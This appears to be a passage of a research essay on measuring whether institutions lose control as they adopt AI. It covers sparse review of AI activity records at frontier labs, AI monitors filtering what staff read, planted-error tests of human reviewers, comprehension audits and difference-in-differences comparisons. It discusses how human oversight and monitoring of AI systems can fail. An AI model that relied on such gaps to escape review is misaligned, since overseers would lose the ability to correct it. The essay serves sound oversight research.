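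A low rate of human review is hard to interpret, because a small sample can be enough if it is random. Fifty random loan files would give a bank a rough idea of its error rate, whether it had a thousand files or a million. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's figures that its staff read about 50 records of AI activity a week, or at most about 0.0001 per cent of the total. But AI monitors flag these records and other software filters them before staff read them, so the sample isn't random and staff may never see a problem that the monitors miss.

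### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Some researchers want to measure the loss of control itself. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, another coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* and chief executive of the forecasting website Metaculus, was trying with others to make a Gradual Disempowerment Index. It doesn't seem to have been published. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030 and threats to American democracy, though Turan's group may be working on theirs elsewhere.

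Duvenaud explained that such an index is difficult to build because claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are vague. To test such a claim, researchers have to define what it means for a group to want something, then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

They also have to decide whether to combine their measurements into one number. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a related index of the power that companies, governments and others have over AI and each other. So far it is a framework without measurements. They warn against treating power as a single quantity or equating it with resources such as money. An average can also hide changes that offset each other. Suppose an index averages two scores, both 50 out of 100. If reviewers get better at catching errors, raising one score to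 70, while policy becomes less responsive to voters, lowering the other to 30, the index stays at 50.

Asking experts to supply the scores might only repeat the dispute, because experts on AI already disagree about how much control people had to lose. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that existing democracy indices may not convince a sceptic because they rely on expert opinion.

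### Rival predictions

A more useful approach is to keep the measures separate and look for those on which the two views predict different results. Neither view has an agreed list of predictions, so the ones below are inferences. The erosion column follows Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The comparison is between institutions that adopt AI and similar ones that don't.

| Measure | Erosion view expects | Against the erosion view | Continuity view expects | Against the continuity view |
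|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by human reviewers | Reviewers miss more errors in AI's work than in colleagues' work | They catch as many after years of using AI | Little difference, since people have always approved work they hadn't read | A larger fall with AI that lasts after people have had time to adapt |
| Appeals won by people wrongly refused | They win less often, because nobody can explain or overrule the system | They win at least as often as before | They win about as rarely as they did against officials | They win less often, though the law and funding for appeals haven't changed |
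| Time to reverse a policy once leaders want to | It grows the longer an institution uses AI | Leaders can drop a system as quickly as a rulebook | It depends on law and politics more than on technology | Leaders try to drop a system and can't for years |
| Ability to work without the system | Staff lose skills and can't easily regain them | Staff regain their old standard with brief practice | Staff lose some skills, as with earlier tools, and relearn them when necessary | Retraining fails, or nobody remains to do it |
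| Similarity of decisions across institutions | All of them refuse the same suitable people | Someone whom one bank refuses succeeds at another as often as before | Decisions overlap no more than under shared rulebooks | Decisions overlap more than shared rulebooks ever made them |
| Response of policy to public opinion | It weakens as governments need people less | It is as strong where AI has replaced many workers | It stays partial and uneven | It weakens most where governments rely most on AI, with no other likely cause |

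Several of these measures can mislead if researchers define them loosely. The total number of successful appeals falls when officials make fewer mistakes, so researchers would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. They should measure the time to reverse a policy from when leaders decide to change it. Robodebt lasted for years mainly because senior people wanted to keep it, so its length is weak evidence of how hard the software was to remove.

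The easiest things to test are how many errors people catch and how well they can work without the system, because one employer can test both in a few months. The hardest is probably how much policy responds to public opinion, as the dispute over Gilens's data showed.

### Planting known errors

Boudreaux told RAND that one warning sign is how often people override an AI system's recommendations. By itself, this figure is ambiguous. Suppose reviewers at a bank override 20 per cent of a model's loan recommendations in the first year and 2 per cent three years later. The model may have improved enough to need little correction, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the files.

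The bank can plant errors to test whether its reviewers are still attentive. It takes 100 applications for which independent experts have established the right decision, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them in with the year's other files. The reviewers are still attentive if they catch 90 of the 100, but not if they catch only 10. Staff who know about the test remove the planted files before they affect anyone.

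The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed, assuming that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that all 200 of the reviewers' overrides were correct. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, the model made about 222 and they missed about 22. If they catch 10 per cent, the model made about 2,000 and they missed about 1,800. In that case the model may not have improved at all since the first year, when reviewers overrode 2,000 recommendations.

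The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If a bank put errors in half its files for a week, its reviewers would probably look more alert than they normally are.

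Airports have used such tests for years, and the results don't suggest that people were reliable before AI. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. So a low score in an office that uses AI doesn't show that AI caused it.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of whether education experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. The second figure matters because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error. The experts caught 51 per cent of false positives, where the AI reports something that isn't there, but only 40 per cent of false negatives, where it misses something that is.

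People may also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases after seeing a planted error, only slightly more than the 17 per cent after seeing a correct output. According to a comment on the post about measuring disempowerment, staff in institutions may spot a fault but do nothing for fear of liability, or respond too slowly. Colleen Taylor recognised and reported the real error at Robodebt, so she would have passed a planted-error test there. A good test would therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrects the decision.

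The results also depend on which errors the testers plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A bank that planted only wrong figures would learn little about whether its reviewers notice a missing document. Litvak also doesn't know how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes in real papers. This is a serious problem for tests of people who review AI, because Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make some kinds of errors that people can't detect from the output alone.

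Reviewers may also try harder if they know about the test. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which sets out a procedure for testing AI's judgment in science, recommends comparing a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. A bank could do the same with its reviewers. If they catch 80 errors when asked to look for them and 30 when given a neutral request, they still have the skill but aren't fully using it.

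Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find out whether staff understand the work. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked an automated system more thoroughly. That would be good for safety, but results from audited teams might then overstate how well unaudited teams understand their work. People may also be able to explain work they could no longer do themselves, so an employer would still need to try working without the AI system.

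### Comparing offices with and without AI

A planted-error test shows how attentive reviewers are, but researchers need a comparison to find out whether AI changed this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they plant 100 errors in each of two groups of welfare offices, then repeat the test two years later, after the first group has adopted AI. Reviewers in the second group still check files that colleagues drafted.

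| | Errors caught before | Errors caught after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopted AI | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Offices with human-drafted files | 80 | 70 | −10 |

Detection fell by 30 points in the offices with AI, but it also fell by 10 points in the offices without it, perhaps because both groups had more files to check. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, AI accounts for the remaining 20 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

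The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the first group was already losing experienced staff and would have fallen by 20 points anyway, AI caused only 10 points of the drop. Researchers can check whether the groups had moved together in earlier years, but something else might still have changed when the AI arrived. The errors they plant must also be equally hard for both groups to catch.

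Chance also makes the estimated effect uncertain. With only 100 errors in each test, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points, even if every error is an independent trial. With 1,000 errors in each test, it would run from about 14 to 26 points.

A reliable result of 20 points would be strong evidence for the erosion view on this measure. Supporters of the continuity view could reply that people need time to get used to any new system. This is a fair reply if the supporters say in advance how long this takes. If detection in the AI offices hasn't recovered by then, they should accept the result as evidence against their view. Supporters of the erosion view should likewise accept a recovery as evidence against theirs, and not just predict that the loss will come later.

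### What makes the evidence hard to get

An office may buy AI because it has too few staff, but short staffing would also make its reviewers miss more errors, so comparing it with offices that don't use AI could be misleading. An agency introducing a system in 40 offices could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which 20 get it first. OpenAI and Penda Health did something similar with clinicians in Nairobi. But the comparison ends once all 40 offices have the system, and a loss of skill may take longer than that to appear.

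Companies hold much of the data. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies report voluntarily and sporadically on how much of their research they have handed to AI, and that each uses its own metrics. They want policymakers to set a minimum standard for this reporting. A bank also has little reason to publish a test showing that its reviewers missed 90 of 100 errors. Boudreaux told RAND that his team was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model affects human decision-making. Outsiders would need access to the institution's records to run an audit.

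Researchers have no proper control group for effects on whole societies. If AI made every government in Europe less dependent on its workers, they couldn't compare Europe with an otherwise identical continent. They could compare countries that adopted AI at different speeds, but those countries differ in many other ways and influence one another. The comparison of welfare offices could have a similar problem. If caseworkers in the second group secretly used chatbots to write their files, AI might also reduce their detection, making the 20-point estimate too low.

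A slow loss may become clear only when it is hard to reverse. Suppose a bank plants 100 errors a year to test its reviewers, and the share they catch falls from 80 per cent by two percentage points a year. The bank would need about six years to distinguish the decline from chance. By then, the bank in the earlier example would have only 75 of its 200 experts left. Planting 1,000 errors a year would reveal the decline in about two years.

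Waiting for proof is therefore risky, but organisations can take useful measurements in the meantime. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A bank, for example, could switch off its model for a week each year and record how many applications its staff could handle and how many they got right. It could decide beforehand what result would make it retrain staff or limit the model. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits.

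Researchers can check whether people still have the ways to regain control that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists: real decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. No test can show directly that a loss of control is permanent, because researchers can't observe today whether people will still be unable to regain it in 100 years.

### Disagreements that measurement can't settle

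Some of the dispute is about what people should value, so two people could agree on every figure and still disagree. Suppose colleagues' drafts in the welfare offices contain 100 errors per 1,000 files, of which reviewers catch 70. AI drafts contain 40, of which reviewers catch 20. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, but 20 errors reach claimants instead of 30. Someone who cares mainly about correct payments will prefer the AI, but someone who thinks officials should be able to recognise and correct what their own office does may not.

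*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Researchers could find out whether people get the schools, wages and laws they want under such an arrangement, but they couldn't determine by measurement whether people also ought to understand how those outcomes came about or take part in the decisions.

People also have to decide whose control counts and how to compare different kinds. A chatbot may help a tenant fight an eviction in the same year that her city council stops understanding its own budget, and there is no natural unit for comparing her gain with the council's loss. Values also partly determine which past to use as a baseline and how much evidence to require before limiting AI. Setting that requirement means weighing the benefits people would lose by limiting AI needlessly against the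 risk of a loss of control they might not be able to reverse.

Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example of how much difference values can make. He put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 per cent. Wiblin asked how much lower the estimate would be if Duvenaud thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said it would probably be only 5 or 10 per cent, even though he would expect the same events.
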